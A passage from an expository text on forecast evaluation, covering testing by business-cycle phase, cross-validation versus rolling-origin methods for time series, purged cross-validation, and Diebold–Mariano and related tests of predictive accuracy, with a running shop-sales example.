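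These percentages are in-sample, and a committee sets the recession dates afterwards, so an investor could not have earned anything like this at the time. In the published paper, Henkel, Martin and Nardari (2011) also report an out-of-sample comparison. Their model beat the historical average return in the United States, but the results across the G7 were mixed. This supports a difference between phases, but a smaller and less general one than the 16% suggests.

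Henkel and colleagues also use the pattern to explain why findings on this subject kept changing. In the 1970s, economists who mostly had data from the long expansion of the 1960s concluded that stock prices follow a random walk. In the mid-1980s, after several recessions, researchers began to report that returns were predictable. After the long booms of the 1980s and 1990s, others doubted it again. If they are right, researchers repeatedly drew general conclusions from whichever phases of the business cycle their data happened to cover.

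Rossi finds the same kind of instability in other forecasts. The Federal Reserve and the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which polls private economists, underpredicted inflation in the 1970s and overpredicted it for two decades after 1980. A standard test over the whole record finds no bias because these errors cancel out. A model that forecasts the pound-dollar exchange rate from the difference in interest rates seemed to beat a random walk until about 1990 and then got worse. Among predictors of stock returns, the ratio of book value to market value did well in the 1970s and 1980s but failed to predict the falls of the early 2000s. The gap in yield between risky and safe corporate bonds did poorly in the earlier decades but predicted the fall of 2008.

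### Choosing the periods

Test periods are useful if they differ in ways that matter for the forecast. For a national economic series, NBER's recession dates are a natural way to divide the record. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis provides them in its FRED database as *NBER based Recession Indicators for the United States*, a monthly series of ones and zeros that a forecaster can join to her errors.

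Even these dates need a convention for which months count as part of a recession. According to NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure*, a recession runs from the month after the peak through the month of the trough. The 2020 recession, with a peak in February and a trough in April, therefore lasted two months. Counting the peak month as well would make it 50% longer, though the extra month would matter little for a long recession.

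A forecast also has two dates, its origin and the month it predicts. A forecast made in December 2007 for December 2008 starts at the peak before the recession and ends deep inside it. Sorting errors by the predicted month shows the conditions in which the model goes wrong, while sorting them by origin shows how much to trust a forecast made in a given phase of the business cycle. The second is closer to what a user needs, if she can recognise the phase at the time. Forecasters should say which date they sorted by.

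Business series often have no official phases, and the national cycle may matter less than local events. The shop owner could instead use calendar years as test periods, since each contains every month once. In the simplified version of her sales, the one-month persistence forecasts have a mean absolute error of 0 in 2023, 25 in 2024 and 0 in 2025. The pooled error of 8 matches none of these years, while the yearly errors show that persistence worked perfectly except for one event.

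Choosing test periods at random, as Cerqueira and colleagues do, avoids having to define phases and leaves the researcher less discretion. But it can miss a rare phase. If recessions make up 13.8% of months, ten months picked independently at random will all fall in expansions about 23% of the time. A forecaster who knows that recessions matter should deliberately include some.

Within each test period, the forecaster moves the origin as usual. The earliest period must leave enough data for the first fit, so a short record may allow only two or three periods. She should avoid using many very short periods, because a period shorter than the longest horizon gives no complete set of forecasts.

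### Reporting and weighting the periods

The overall average depends on the mix of periods, so the forecaster should first report the dates, number of forecasts, model error and skill over a simple benchmark for each period.

Armstrong gives an example of what an overall score can hide. In 1884, the American army sergeant J. P. Finley forecast whether tornadoes would occur and was right in 917 of 934 cases, or 98.2%. He would have scored 98.5% by always forecasting no tornado, but he would then have missed all 14 tornadoes that occurred. He correctly forecast 11 of them, which is what people living in their path cared about. Recessions are more common than tornadoes, but a forecasting model's average score still mostly reflects its accuracy in expansions, even though its accuracy in recessions may matter more.

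If the forecaster needs a single figure, she can combine the period averages $\bar L_k$ with weights that add up to 1:

$$\bar L = \sum_{k} w_k \bar L_k.$$

Pooling all the forecasts weights each period by its share of the test data. For models A and B, pooling a test on the 2010s gives recessions a weight of zero. Weighting the phases equally gives recessions 50%, and B wins by 2.1 to 3.5, but no modern economy spends half its time in recession. The most defensible weights are the shares of time the forecaster expects each phase to take up when she uses the forecasts. For a model that will run for many years, the post-war recession share of 13.8% is a reasonable start. For a forecast of the next few months, the relevant weight is the chance of a recession in those months.

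It may be easier to report the break-even share. If A is better in expansions by $g_e$ and B is better in recessions by $g_r$, then B wins overall when the share of recession months exceeds

$$p^* = \frac{g_e}{g_e + g_r}.$$

With $g_e = 0.2$ and $g_r = 3.0$, this gives the 6.25% from before. A reader can use her own weights, and should choose B if she expects recessions more often than that. If errors in a recession also do more harm, for instance because a firm with little cash cannot absorb a bad forecast, she can include that harm in the loss, so that the weights still reflect only how often she expects recessions.

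### When there are only a few cycles

A forecaster who follows this advice will have few recessions to test on. The post-war average implies about twelve American business cycles between 1945 and 2020, and a monthly record that starts in 2000 contains only three recessions, which lasted 8, 18 and 2 months. No formula can make up for having so few. A single long test period leaves the same uncertainty and gives the forecaster no way to see it.

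She can at least check how much her conclusion depends on the few recessions she has. At a recession share of 13.8%, B's advantage in recessions has to be more than 1.25 to offset its 0.2 disadvantage in expansions. The measured advantage is 3.0. If it comes from one recession, and she thinks the next one could give an advantage of only 1, the case for B is weak. If B was ahead by at least 2 in each of three recessions, the case is much stronger, even though three is a small number.

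Armstrong suggests adding cases from analogous series, such as car sales in other countries when forecasting car sales in one. The shop owner might look at a similar shop in another town. But recessions often cross borders, so the recessions of seven countries in 2008 are far from independent.

Armstrong also suggests backcasting, or forecasting backwards in time, which can add test periods from before the training data begins. In one test, on sales of photographic goods in 17 countries, he found that six-year backcasts were about as accurate as six-year forecasts. In two studies by another researcher, the errors were also close. For agriculture, forestry and fishing, they were 4.0 in both directions at one year, and 12.5 backwards against 11.0 forwards at eight years. For basic metals at eight years, they were 39.8 backwards and 48.2 forwards. Few people have tested the method. It suits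 models that use causes such as income or prices better than models that follow a series from month to month. A backcast also uses knowledge of how things turned out, so it is better used as a supplement to a test in time order.

### When old cycles may no longer apply

A longer history includes more business cycles, but the economy changes over time. Between 1854 and 1919, the average contraction lasted 21.6 months and the average expansion 26.6, so the economy spent nearly half its time in recession. Using the average for 1854 to 2020 would put the recession share at 29%, more than double the post-war figure. Rossi adds that many economic series became much less volatile in the mid-1980s and that the relationships between them changed abruptly again in the crisis of 2007–2009.

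Dropping old periods also makes the estimate less precise, and the earlier formula shows roughly by how much. Suppose a forecaster has five periods of 24 months, and the four oldest come from an era in which the average loss differed from today's by $\delta$. Averaging all five gives an estimate that is off by $0.8\delta$, with a variance of 0.016. Using only the latest period removes the bias but raises the variance to 0.082. Keeping all five gives the lower expected squared error as long as $\delta$ is below about 0.32, which is larger than the usual difference between periods in this example. The forecaster should therefore drop old periods only when the change is large.

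Henkel and colleagues distinguish between structural breaks and recurring phases. After a structural break, old data lose their value. If the economy moves back and forth between recurring phases, data from past recessions remain informative about the next one, however long ago they occurred. The forecaster can look for signs of either in the separate results. If two models ranked the same way in each of the last four recessions, the phases probably recur. If one model's advantage shrinks steadily from one period to the next, she should rely mostly on the latest periods. She can see such a trend only if she reports the periods in date order.

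If a series has its first structural break after the available data end, no choice of test periods helps. Hewamalage and colleagues warn that every way of splitting the series, including the rolling origin, will then badly understate the error.

### When the researcher picks the periods afterwards

Choosing periods after seeing the errors carries the same risk as choosing among cuts. In the example with five periods of 24 months, the average loss in one period has a standard deviation of 0.29, so a researcher who reports only the best of the five will understate the model's loss by about 0.33 on average. Researchers can again avoid this by fixing the list of periods in advance and reporting every period on it.

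It helps to use dates set by someone else, which the researcher cannot adjust, and to try a second reasonable definition. Zarnowitz did the latter with growth cycles, which separate quarters of above-trend growth from quarters of below-trend growth. The errors for real growth were 1.3 in above-trend quarters and 2.1 in below-trend quarters, compared with 1.2 in the NBER's expansions and 3.0 in its contractions. For all four variables, the difference shrank but kept its direction, which makes it less likely that the result depends on the exact dates.

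Finding the periods from the errors themselves is riskier. In *Comment on Cakici, Fieberg, Neumaier, Poddig, and Zaremba*, Farmer, Schmidt and Timmermann (2024) describe a coding mistake in their own earlier study. They had reported that stock returns are predictable only in certain "pockets" of time, which they identified by comparing their model's recent errors with those of a simple average. When Cakici and colleagues tried to replicate the study, they found that the program also used errors from later days to decide whether a given day belonged to a pocket. The return forecasts used only past data, but an investor could not have known when to rely on them.

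After the correction, the program found many more pockets, most of them very short, and the evidence that investors could have used them became much weaker and often disappeared. Farmer and colleagues then shrank each forecast two-thirds of the way towards zero, to reduce noise, and required a pocket to last at least 21 trading days. These changes restored their main conclusions, which they report also hold for other amounts of shrinkage. However, they made the changes after seeing the corrected method fail, so the result needs confirmation on data from later years.

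Farmer and colleagues compare their pockets of predictability with recessions, which investors also learn about only after several months. Sorting forecast errors by phases identified later is a valid way to learn when a model works, but it doesn't show that a forecaster could have switched models at the right moment. A switching rule is part of the method, so the test has to run it at every forecast origin and count its wrong and late choices in the score.

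## How close the estimated error comes to the true one

Researchers can check how well a test on past data estimates a model's later error. They hide the last part of a series and apply the testing procedure to the rest to get an error estimate $\hat g$. They then fit the model to all the data before the hidden part and measure its error $L$ on the hidden part. The procedure was pessimistic if $\hat g - L$ is positive and optimistic if it is negative.

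Over many series, the average gap is the procedure's bias and the scatter of the gaps is its variance:

$$E\left[(\hat g - L)^2\right] = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

On this measure, a procedure that is always 5 items too low is therefore closer to the truth than one that is right on average but typically misses by 10.

### Cross-validation for data in time order

Cross-validation uses more of the record by giving up time order. The forecaster first turns the series into rows, each holding one value to forecast and the $p$ values before it. With $p = 12$, the shop's 60 months give 48 rows, because the first 12 months lack a full year before them. She then divides the rows into folds, usually ten. For each fold, she fits a model to the other folds and tests it on that one.

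Random cross-validation shuffles the rows before dividing them into folds, while blocked cross-validation keeps neighbouring rows together. Neighbouring rows share many of the same values, so two other versions drop the training rows closest to the test rows. Modified cross-validation drops them after shuffling, and hv-blocked cross-validation drops them on both sides of a block. The table shows how many rows are left for training with 100 rows, ten folds and a gap of five rows on each side.

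| Version | Test rows in each fold | Training rows left |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 10 scattered | 90 |
| Modified | 10 scattered | about 31 |
| Blocked | 10 neighbouring | 90 |
| hv-blocked | 10 neighbouring | 80 (85 for the first and last blocks) |

The modified version loses about two-thirds of its training data, so the model it tests may be much weaker than the final one.

The advantage of cross-validation is that it uses all the data. With 100 rows, a single test on the last 30 leaves 70 for training and yields 30 errors, while ten-fold cross-validation trains on 90 rows at a time and yields 100 errors. If the errors were independent, averaging 100 of them would give a standard error about 45% lower than averaging 30. For this reason, Bergmeir and Benítez criticise the custom of reserving the end of the series for testing in *On the use of cross-validation for time series predictor evaluation*.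 On stationary series, they found that cross-validation estimated the error more accurately than a single test at the end, and they recommended the blocked version.

### When ordinary cross-validation is valid

*A note on the validity of cross-validation for evaluating autoregressive time series* (Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo, 2018) shows that random cross-validation can be valid for purely autoregressive models, even though some training rows come from after the test rows. These models forecast a series only from its own past values. The result requires the model's errors to be uncorrelated, which happens, for example, when the model includes all the past values that matter, with or without some that don't.

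Each value can be written as $y_t = f(y_{t-1}, \dots, y_{t-p}) + \varepsilon_t$, where $\varepsilon_t$ is the error. Suppose March is the test month and April is in the training data. If the model captures everything predictable, April's row helps to estimate $f$, as any other row would, but contains no information about March's error. If the model misses a slow rise in demand, the errors of March and April will be alike. A flexible model trained on April can then partly reproduce March's error, so the estimated error will be too low.

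Hewamalage and colleagues recommend checking for this with the Ljung–Box test on the out-of-sample errors. If $r_k$ is the correlation between errors $k$ steps apart, the test statistic for $n$ errors and the first $m$ correlations is

$$Q = n(n+2)\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{r_k^2}{n-k}.$$

With 100 errors and $m = 1$, a correlation of 0.3 gives $Q = 9.3$, well above the 5% threshold of 3.84, so the forecaster should improve the model before she trusts cross-validation. A correlation of 0.1 gives $Q = 1.0$, which is no cause for concern.

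Some models, such as exponential smoothing and recurrent neural networks, cannot use random cross-validation. They carry an internal state from one time step to the next, so they cannot easily skip the months held out for testing. Hewamalage and colleagues consider the rolling origin the only feasible test for them.

Lusompa (2025), in *A Note on the Finite Sample Bias in Time Series Cross-Validation*, argues that uncorrelated errors are not enough even for autoregressive models. Let $\mu_i$ be the predictable part of $y_i$, $\varepsilon_i$ the unpredictable part with variance $\sigma^2$, and $\tilde\mu_i$ the forecast from a model fitted to all the other rows. The expected squared error in cross-validation is

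$$E\left[(y_i - \tilde\mu_i)^2\right] = \sigma^2 + E\left[(\mu_i - \tilde\mu_i)^2\right] - 2E\left[\tilde\mu_i\varepsilon_i\right].$$

The forecaster wants to know the noise $\sigma^2$ and the model's distance from the truth, $E[(\mu_i - \tilde\mu_i)^2]$. The term $-2E[\tilde\mu_i\varepsilon_i]$ is a bias. It is zero when the rows are independent, because the other rows don't depend on $\varepsilon_i$. In a time series, an unexpectedly good March raises the March figure, which is an input in April's row and affects later months. The model trains on those later rows, so its forecast for March depends slightly on March's own error. Only the last row is unaffected, because no row follows it.

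Since the bias can differ between models, it could change which one looks best. However, Lusompa does not calculate its size and notes that it disappears as the record grows. Bergmeir and colleagues simulated series of only 200 values and found cross-validation more accurate than a test at the end of the series, as long as the model was correctly specified, so the bias is probably small in such cases. Lusompa suggests block methods for anyone concerned about it.

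A more serious limit is that these results apply to stationary series. In the simplified version of the shop's sales, 1,200 a month until June 2024 and 900 afterwards, suppose that the owner forecasts with the mean of all her training data. At the end of 2024 she estimates the error in three ways:

| Estimate made in December 2024 | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| Cross-validation, leaving out one month at a time | 67 |
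| Rolling origin, one step ahead, January to December 2024 | 142 |
| Rolling origin, one step ahead, July to December 2024 | 284 |
| Error that the forecast will make in 2025, if sales stay at 900 | 262.5 |

Cross-validation gives the lowest error estimate because 42 of its 48 test months come from before the drop, when the overall mean was a good forecast. The rolling-origin estimate over all of 2024 is also far too low, because half of its test months come from before the drop.

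### Eleven procedures on real and artificial series

Cerqueira and colleagues ran one of the largest comparisons of these procedures. They used 62 real series of 949 to 3,000 values, mostly recorded half-hourly, hourly or daily. The series included water consumption in Porto, air quality in an Italian city, river flows and stock prices. They also simulated three stationary processes 1,000 times each, with 200 values per series.

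They set aside the last 30% of each series to measure the true error and applied eleven procedures to the first 70%. Four were the versions of cross-validation above, five were forms of prequential testing, and the other two were a single test on the last 30% of that 70% and a test repeated at ten random origins. The model forecast one step ahead with rules learned from past values. Two other kinds of model led to similar conclusions.

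For a series of 3,000 values, 2,100 were available to the procedures. At each random origin, the model trained on the previous 1,260 values and forecast the next 210. The origin could therefore lie anywhere from value 1,260 to value 1,890, and all the test data came from the last 40% of those 2,100 values.

For each series, Cerqueira and colleagues ranked the procedures by the gap $|\hat g - L|$ between the estimated and true errors, then averaged the ranks. On the artificial series, cross-validation generally beat a single test at the end of the series. Prequential testing in blocks did best when each value depended on the previous three values. When each value depended on the previous random shock, hv-blocked cross-validation did best and prequential testing did worst.

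On the real series, the tests at random origins had the best average rank, followed closely by the single test at the end of each series. Random cross-validation was the best procedure on the 31 series classed as stationary and one of the worst on the other 31. Cross-validation tended to understate the error, while the procedures that keep the data in time order tended to overstate it.

In the final version, published in 2020, they enlarged the collection to 174 real series, and some of the results changed:

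| Finding | 62 series | 174 series |
|---|---|---|
| Best procedure on stationary series | Random cross-validation | Blocked cross-validation |
| Random cross-validation on stationary series | Best | Among the worst |
| Best procedure on non-stationary series | Tests at random origins and the single test at the end | Tests at random origins, followed by the blocked versions of cross-validation |
| Procedures that tended to understate the error | Cross-validation in general | Random and modified cross-validation, and prequential testing one value at a time |

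The result for random origins on non-stationary series held in the larger collection, but the result for random cross-validation on stationary series reversed. Blocked cross-validation did much better in the larger study. It no longer underestimated the error, and it was nearly as accurate as random origins even on non-stationary series.

### How much the comparison proves

Average ranks show which procedure is usually closer to the true error, but not by how much. If every procedure came within 1% of the true error, the ranking would hardly matter. Cerqueira and colleagues partly address this with a statistical test that treats differences of up to 2.5% as ties, and the random origins still beat most of the other procedures.

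The "true" error is also uncertain, because it comes from one final period. In the numerical example of the previous section, the average loss over a single period of 120 months had a standard error of 0.22, so even an estimate exactly equal to the long-run loss would typically miss the measured loss by that much. If one procedure has a standard error of 0.13 and another has 0.22, and their estimates are independent and normally distributed, the better procedure would come closer to the measured error on only about 58% of series. In nearly one in five groups of 31 series, the worse procedure would come closer on most of the series. This may be why the result for stationary series changed when their number rose from 31 to 97.

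The 62 series are not all independent evidence. Thirteen come from the same set of air-quality measurements, and ten are aerospace stock prices over the same days in 1988 to 1991, so a single shock can affect a whole group. The held-out period can also favour a method that does not usually win. In *Yield Curve Forecasting using Machine Learning and Econometrics*, ARIMA and persistence were the most accurate methods overall but not in one of the time blocks.

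Hewamalage and colleagues object that Cerqueira and colleagues used flexible machine-learning models without adapting them to changing series. Knowing which procedure best estimates a model's error is of limited use if the model forecasts badly. They recommend first removing a regular trend or seasonal pattern, after which cross-validation may be valid for what remains.

In the shop example, the gap between the estimated and true error depends heavily on the model. Persistence is wrong only in July 2024, so leaving out one month at a time gives a mean absolute error of 300 ÷ 47, or about 6 items. If sales stay at 900, its true error in 2025 is 0, so the gap is about 6 items, compared with about 195 when the forecast is the mean of all past data. The objection may be less serious for the 62 series than Hewamalage and colleagues suggest, because the 2019 version lists how many times each series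 was differenced to remove a trend, though differencing doesn't remove every kind of change.

The design may also favour tests near the end of the record. The random origins and the single final test both use recent data, which are closest to the hidden period, while cross-validation gives the oldest rows as much weight as the newest. Random origins may therefore do well as much because their test data are recent as because there are several tests. The comparison does not directly support testing in several phases of the business cycle, because no random origin falls in the first 60% of the available data.

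### Changing the series on purpose

Researchers cannot control how much the process behind a real series changes, so Schnaubelt (2019), in *A comparison of machine learning model validation schemes for non-stationary time series*, simulated series that change in known ways. Each had 10,000 values, with the last 2,000 set aside to measure the true error, and he repeated each setting 1,000 times. He measured error as the share of the variance that the model leaves unexplained. The table gives the typical gap between the estimated and true shares for a linear model, in percentage points. This is the root mean squared gap, so it includes both bias and variance.

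| What changes over time | Test on last 10% | Random cross-validation | Blocked cross-validation | Growing window, next block scored | Growing window, all later data scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.0 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Mean jumps at random | 10.4 | 16.1 | 10.6 | 10.5 | 12.4 |
| Coefficients shrink by 10% | 3.4 | 4.4 | 4.1 | 3.1 | 2.9 |
| Coefficients wander at random | 9.7 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 12.6 | 10.9 |
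| Coefficients rise and fall in cycles | 7.0 | 5.3 | 5.1 | 5.5 | 5.8 |

When the process doesn't change, cross-validation estimates the true error slightly better than a growing window does. When the process moves to new values, random cross-validation is the worst choice. When it moves in cycles, cross-validation is the best again, because old rows remain useful, as data from past recessions do.

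Schnaubelt explains the pattern with an approximate formula for a model with one past value. Let $\phi_t$ be the coefficient during training and $\phi_v$ the coefficient during the test, with $n$ training observations. Without a term for changes within the training data, the share of variance that the model accounts for is

$$R^2 \approx \phi_v^2 - (\phi_v - \phi_t)^2 - \frac{1-\phi_t^2}{n}.$$

If the coefficient falls from 0.6 to 0.5, the change lowers $R^2$ by 0.01 regardless of how much data the model has. Imprecision in the estimated coefficient lowers it by 0.0064 with 100 observations and by 0.0006 with 1,000. More training data therefore help most when the record is short, while testing close to the present matters more when it is long. The choice of a training window involves the same trade-off.

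The best procedure also depends on how fast the coefficients change. When they shrank by less than about 6% over the record, all procedures except the single test at the end did about equally well. Between 6% and 18%, growing windows were best, and above 18% the test on the last 10% was best. When the coefficients shrank by 10%, blocked cross-validation did best on records shorter than about 2,000 values.

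Schnaubelt then ran the comparison on American stock data from 1990 to 2015. The models predicted whether each stock in a group of 250 would beat the group's median return that day. With a random forest, random cross-validation typically missed the true error rate by 1.0 percentage points, while a growing window scored on all later data missed it by 0.5. Models for this kind of task are typically right only about 54% of the time, so a one-point miss is about a quarter of their advantage over guessing.

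### Why estimates come out too high or too low

On a stable series, a test that respects time order overestimates the final model's error, because the tested models are trained on less data. In Schnaubelt's stationary simulations, the growing window overstated the unexplained share by 0.4 percentage points on average, while random cross-validation was almost exactly right.

When a series changes over time, the estimated error is usually too low. When the coefficients shrank, the series became harder to forecast, so every past test was easier than the real task. Random cross-validation understated the unexplained share by 3.2 points, the growing window scored on the next block by 1.8 and the test on the last 10% by 0.8. On the stock data, every procedure underestimated the error, including those that respect time order, so a rolling origin does not guarantee an unbiased estimate. If a series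 becomes easier to forecast, all of these estimates may be too high.

Cerqueira and colleagues cite similar results from a 2018 study by Mozetič and others, including Cerqueira, that tested models for classifying the sentiment of tweets on several large, time-ordered datasets. The best cross-validation procedure and the best out-of-sample procedure did not differ significantly. Random cross-validation was significantly worse than blocked cross-validation. All versions of cross-validation tended to understate the error, while the out-of-sample procedures tended to overstate it.

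Hewamalage and colleagues generally prefer a rolling origin for long series but recommend cross-validation for short ones, provided the forecaster first deals with non-stationarity and correlated errors. The shop owner's series is short and has a break in it, so she has reasons to use both. She could model the change from the previous month, compare settings with blocked cross-validation, and estimate the final error with a rolling origin. If the two procedures give very different errors for the same model, as with the 67 and 142 above, she has reason to suspect that the series has changed and to look at the errors in date order.

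### The objection that history happened only once

A walk-forward test uses only the sequence of events that occurred. If a strategy did well from 2010 to 2019, an investor cannot tell from the test how it would have done had the crashes and recoveries come in another order. Some finance researchers therefore consider walk-forward results too dependent on a single historical path. In 2017 Marcos López de Prado, an investment researcher, proposed purged cross-validation, which he later extended to produce several paths.

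Purging deals with outcomes that take several days to become known. Suppose a model uses data up to each day to predict the return over the next two days, and the test block is days 9 to 12. The outcomes for days 7 and 8 depend on prices in the test block. The outcome for day 12 depends on prices on days 13 and 14, which would otherwise be training days. The researcher therefore removes days 7, 8, 13 and 14 from the training data. She can also add an embargo, a further gap after the test block, in case markets react slowly. With 1,000 observations and an embargo of 5%, she drops the 50 observations after each test block.

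Combinatorial purged cross-validation divides the record into $N$ consecutive groups and tests on every possible choice of $k$ groups, training on the rest after purging. The number of splits and the number of times it tests each group are

$$\binom{N}{k} \quad\text{and}\quad \binom{N-1}{k-1}.$$

With $N = 6$ and $k = 2$, there are 15 splits, and each group is tested five times. The researcher can combine these tests into five paths, each covering the whole record once, and look at the spread of the five results instead of a single figure. This requires 15 fits, and the number grows quickly, reaching 120 with 10 groups and 3 test groups.

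However, the five paths all cover the same days with the same outcomes, and differ only in the data used to fit the model. If the record contains one recession, that recession appears in every path. The spread between paths therefore shows how sensitive the result is to the training data, but gives little information about how the model would do in a different recession.

Purging also does not solve the problem of change, because most test blocks are still followed by training data, from which the model can learn about the change. In Schnaubelt's simulations, leaving a gap of five values around each block made almost no difference to blocked cross-validation. But his models forecast one step ahead, so the outcomes did not overlap. Purging should matter more when each outcome covers several days.

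Combinatorial purged cross-validation is most useful for checking whether a strategy depends on a particular training period. A walk-forward test is still needed to show how the strategy would have done with only the data available at the time. Researchers can also simulate new paths from a fitted model, but those paths contain only the kinds of change that the model allows.

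## Deciding whether one model forecasts better than another

At the end of a test, one model nearly always has the lower average loss, even if both are equally accurate in the long run. *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later* (Diebold, 2012) gives the example of two forecasts of American inflation. The one from a survey had a mean squared error of 1.80, and the one from bond prices had 1.92. The forecaster needs to know whether the gap of 0.12 reflects a real difference in accuracy or only chance.

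### The Diebold–Mariano test

Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published the standard test in 1995. For each date, the forecaster subtracts one forecast's loss from the other's:

$$d_t = L(e_{1t}) - L(e_{2t}).$$

If the two forecasts are equally accurate, this loss difference averages zero in the long run. With $n$ differences and an average of $\bar d$, the test statistic is

$$DM = \frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{S/n}}, \qquad S = \gamma_0 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{K}\gamma_k,$$

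where $\gamma_0$ is the variance of $d_t$ and $\gamma_k$ is the covariance between differences $k$ steps apart. $S$ is the long-run variance. It replaces the ordinary variance because neighbouring loss differences are often correlated, in which case they contain less information than independent ones. In large samples the statistic follows a standard normal distribution, so a value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

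Suppose the inflation example uses 100 forecasts, and the loss difference has a standard deviation of 1. If the differences are independent, the standard error is 0.1 and the statistic is −1.2. Equally accurate forecasts would produce a gap at least that large about 23% of the time. If neighbouring differences have a correlation of 0.3, $S$ rises from 1 to 1.6 and the statistic becomes −0.95. Even with independent differences, the forecaster would need about 267 forecasts for a gap of 0.12 to be significant.

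The test uses only the losses, so it also works for forecasts from surveys, expert judgement and proprietary commercial models. It assumes only that the loss difference is stationary. Diebold thinks this is often a reasonable approximation, partly because a shock that raises both losses equally cancels out in the difference. He recommends plotting the differences and checking them for trends and breaks.

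Suppose the shop owner compares two one-month forecasts over 2024, persistence and the mean of all past sales, using the simplified sales of 1,200 a month until June and 900 afterwards. The forecasts have the same errors through July. For the next five months persistence is perfect, while the mean misses by between 268 and 293 items. Using absolute errors, the statistic is about 2.9 if she treats the twelve differences as independent, and about 1.9 if she allows for correlation over two months, with weights that decline with distance. All of this evidence comes from one event, the drop in sales, which a plot would show but the statistic does not.

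### Why overlapping forecasts carry less information

Long-horizon forecasts made close together overlap. A twelve-month forecast from January and one from February have eleven months in common, so a shock in any of those months affects both errors. Rossi and Inoue (2012), in *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size*, point out that even optimal forecasts $h$ steps ahead can have correlated errors when they are made up to $h-1$ steps apart.

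For a random walk with normally distributed steps, the loss of information has a simple formula. The error of the persistence forecast is the sum of the $h$ steps after the origin. Two errors $k$ months apart share $h-k$ of those steps, so their correlation is $1-k/h$. For normal variables, the correlation between the squares is the square of that, $(1-k/h)^2$. Compared with independent errors, the variance of the average squared error is therefore larger by a factor of about

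$$1 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{h-1}\left(1-\frac{k}{h}\right)^2 = \frac{2h^2+1}{3h}.$$

The factor is 1 for one-month forecasts, 2.1 for three months and 8.0 for twelve. Sixty monthly squared errors at a twelve-month horizon therefore carry about as much information as 7.5 independent ones.

This factor applies to the losses of one forecast. A loss difference can lose more information or less, depending on how the two forecasts differ. Suppose a rival to persistence adds a constant $c$ for every month ahead. Its error is $e - hc$, where $e$ is the persistence error, so the loss difference is

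$$d = e^2 - (e-hc)^2 = 2hc\,e - h^2c^2.$$

If the loss difference moves in line with the persistence error $e$, its correlation at a distance of $k$ months is $1-k/h$, and the variance of the mean loss difference is $h$ times what it would be without correlation. At $h=12$, sixty differences then carry only as much information as five independent ones. But if the rival differs from persistence by a new random amount each month, unrelated to anything else, the loss differences are uncorrelated and all sixty count in full. The forecaster therefore has to estimate the long-run variance from the loss differences themselves.

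That estimate is shaky when the horizon is long and the record short. With equal weights on all $h-1$ covariances, it can even come out negative, so researchers often use weights that decline with distance. David Harvey, Stephen Leybourne and Paul Newbold proposed a widely used small-sample correction, which multiplies the statistic by

$$\sqrt{\frac{n+1-2h+h(h-1)/n}{n}}$$

and compares the result with a t-distribution instead of the normal. With 60 forecasts at a horizon of twelve, the multiplier is 0.81. A statistic of 2.2 becomes 1.8, below the new threshold of 2.0.

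### Better in principle or better in use

When the forecasts come from models, "more accurate" can mean two things. Suppose the outcome is $\beta x + \varepsilon$, where the predictor $x$ and the noise $\varepsilon$ both have variance 1. A small model ignores $x$ and always forecasts zero, so its expected squared error is $1+\beta^2$. A larger model estimates $\beta$ from the latest $w$ observations, and its expected squared error is about $1 + 1/w$.

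With $\beta = 0.1$, the small model's error is 1.010. The larger model's error would be 1 if the true $\beta$ were known. When $\beta$ is estimated from a window of 60 observations, the larger model's error is 1.017, so the small model forecasts better. With 400 observations, the larger model's error falls to 1.0025 and it forecasts better. The two models have equal errors at 100 observations.

*Advances in Forecast Evaluation* (Clark and McCracken, 2011), a survey of the field, distinguishes population-level predictive ability, which is accuracy at the true coefficients, from finite-sample predictive ability, which is accuracy with estimated coefficients. A test of population-level ability can favour the larger model even when the smaller one had the lower error in that same test. This result is useful to an economist who wants to know whether $x$ matters at all, but the shop owner would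 choose the wrong model if she relied on it.

### Tests at the true coefficients

Kenneth West worked out the first kind of test in 1996. The forecast errors come from models with estimated coefficients, so his variance has one term for the losses at the true coefficients, one for the estimation error, and one for the covariance between the two. The weight of the estimation-error term depends on the training window, and the table gives this weight for different ratios of the number of forecasts $P$ to the number of observations $R$ in the first fit.

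| $P/R$ | Growing window | Sliding window | Coefficients estimated once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.28 | 0.93 | 5.00 |

If the forecaster estimates the coefficients only once, the same estimation error enters every forecast and never averages out. Using one scheme's critical values with another scheme can therefore make a result look more certain than it is. The ordinary Diebold–Mariano statistic works without a correction for estimation error when $P$ is small compared with $R$, or when neither model contains the other and the forecaster both fits and scores them by squared error.

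Comparing nested models, where the larger model is the smaller one plus extra predictors, requires different critical values. If the extra predictors are useless, the two models are identical at their true coefficients, so their loss difference is always zero and has no variance. In practice the larger model still has to estimate the useless coefficients, so it tends to forecast slightly worse. A forecaster who uses ±1.96 will therefore miss many predictors that do help.

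Hansen and Timmermann (2012), in *Choice of Sample Split in Out-of-Sample Forecast Evaluation*, found a simple form for the distribution with a growing window. The statistic is the total reduction in squared error from using the larger model, divided by the larger model's mean squared error. For two useless predictors, one-step forecasts and constant noise, its average is $2\ln\rho$, where $\rho$ is the share of the sample before the first forecast. The 5% critical value is

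$$2\left[\ln\rho - \sqrt{1-\rho}\,\ln(0.1)\right].$$

If the forecaster cuts the sample in half, the average is −1.39 and the critical value is 1.87. With 100 forecasts, the larger model's mean squared error has to be only about 1.9% lower for the difference to be significant. If she starts forecasting after a fifth of the sample, the critical value is 0.90.

Todd Clark and Kenneth West proposed a simpler adjustment, which removes the expected cost of estimating useless coefficients. The forecaster replaces the loss difference with

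$$e_1^2 - \left[e_2^2 - (\hat y_1 - \hat y_2)^2\right],$$

where model 2 is the larger one, and can then usually rely on normal critical values. If the outcome is 1 and the forecasts are 0 and 0.2, the plain difference is 0.36 and the adjusted one is 0.40. The adjustment always favours the larger model, so it suits the question of whether the extra predictors matter and not the question of which forecast to use.

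### Tests of the whole method

*Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability* (Giacomini and White, 2003) compares the accuracy of forecasting methods as they are used, where a method includes the model, the way it is estimated and the training window. The test keeps the sliding window at a fixed length while the number of forecasts grows, so estimation error remains part of what it measures. It covers nested models and many kinds of estimator, and it does not require stationary data.

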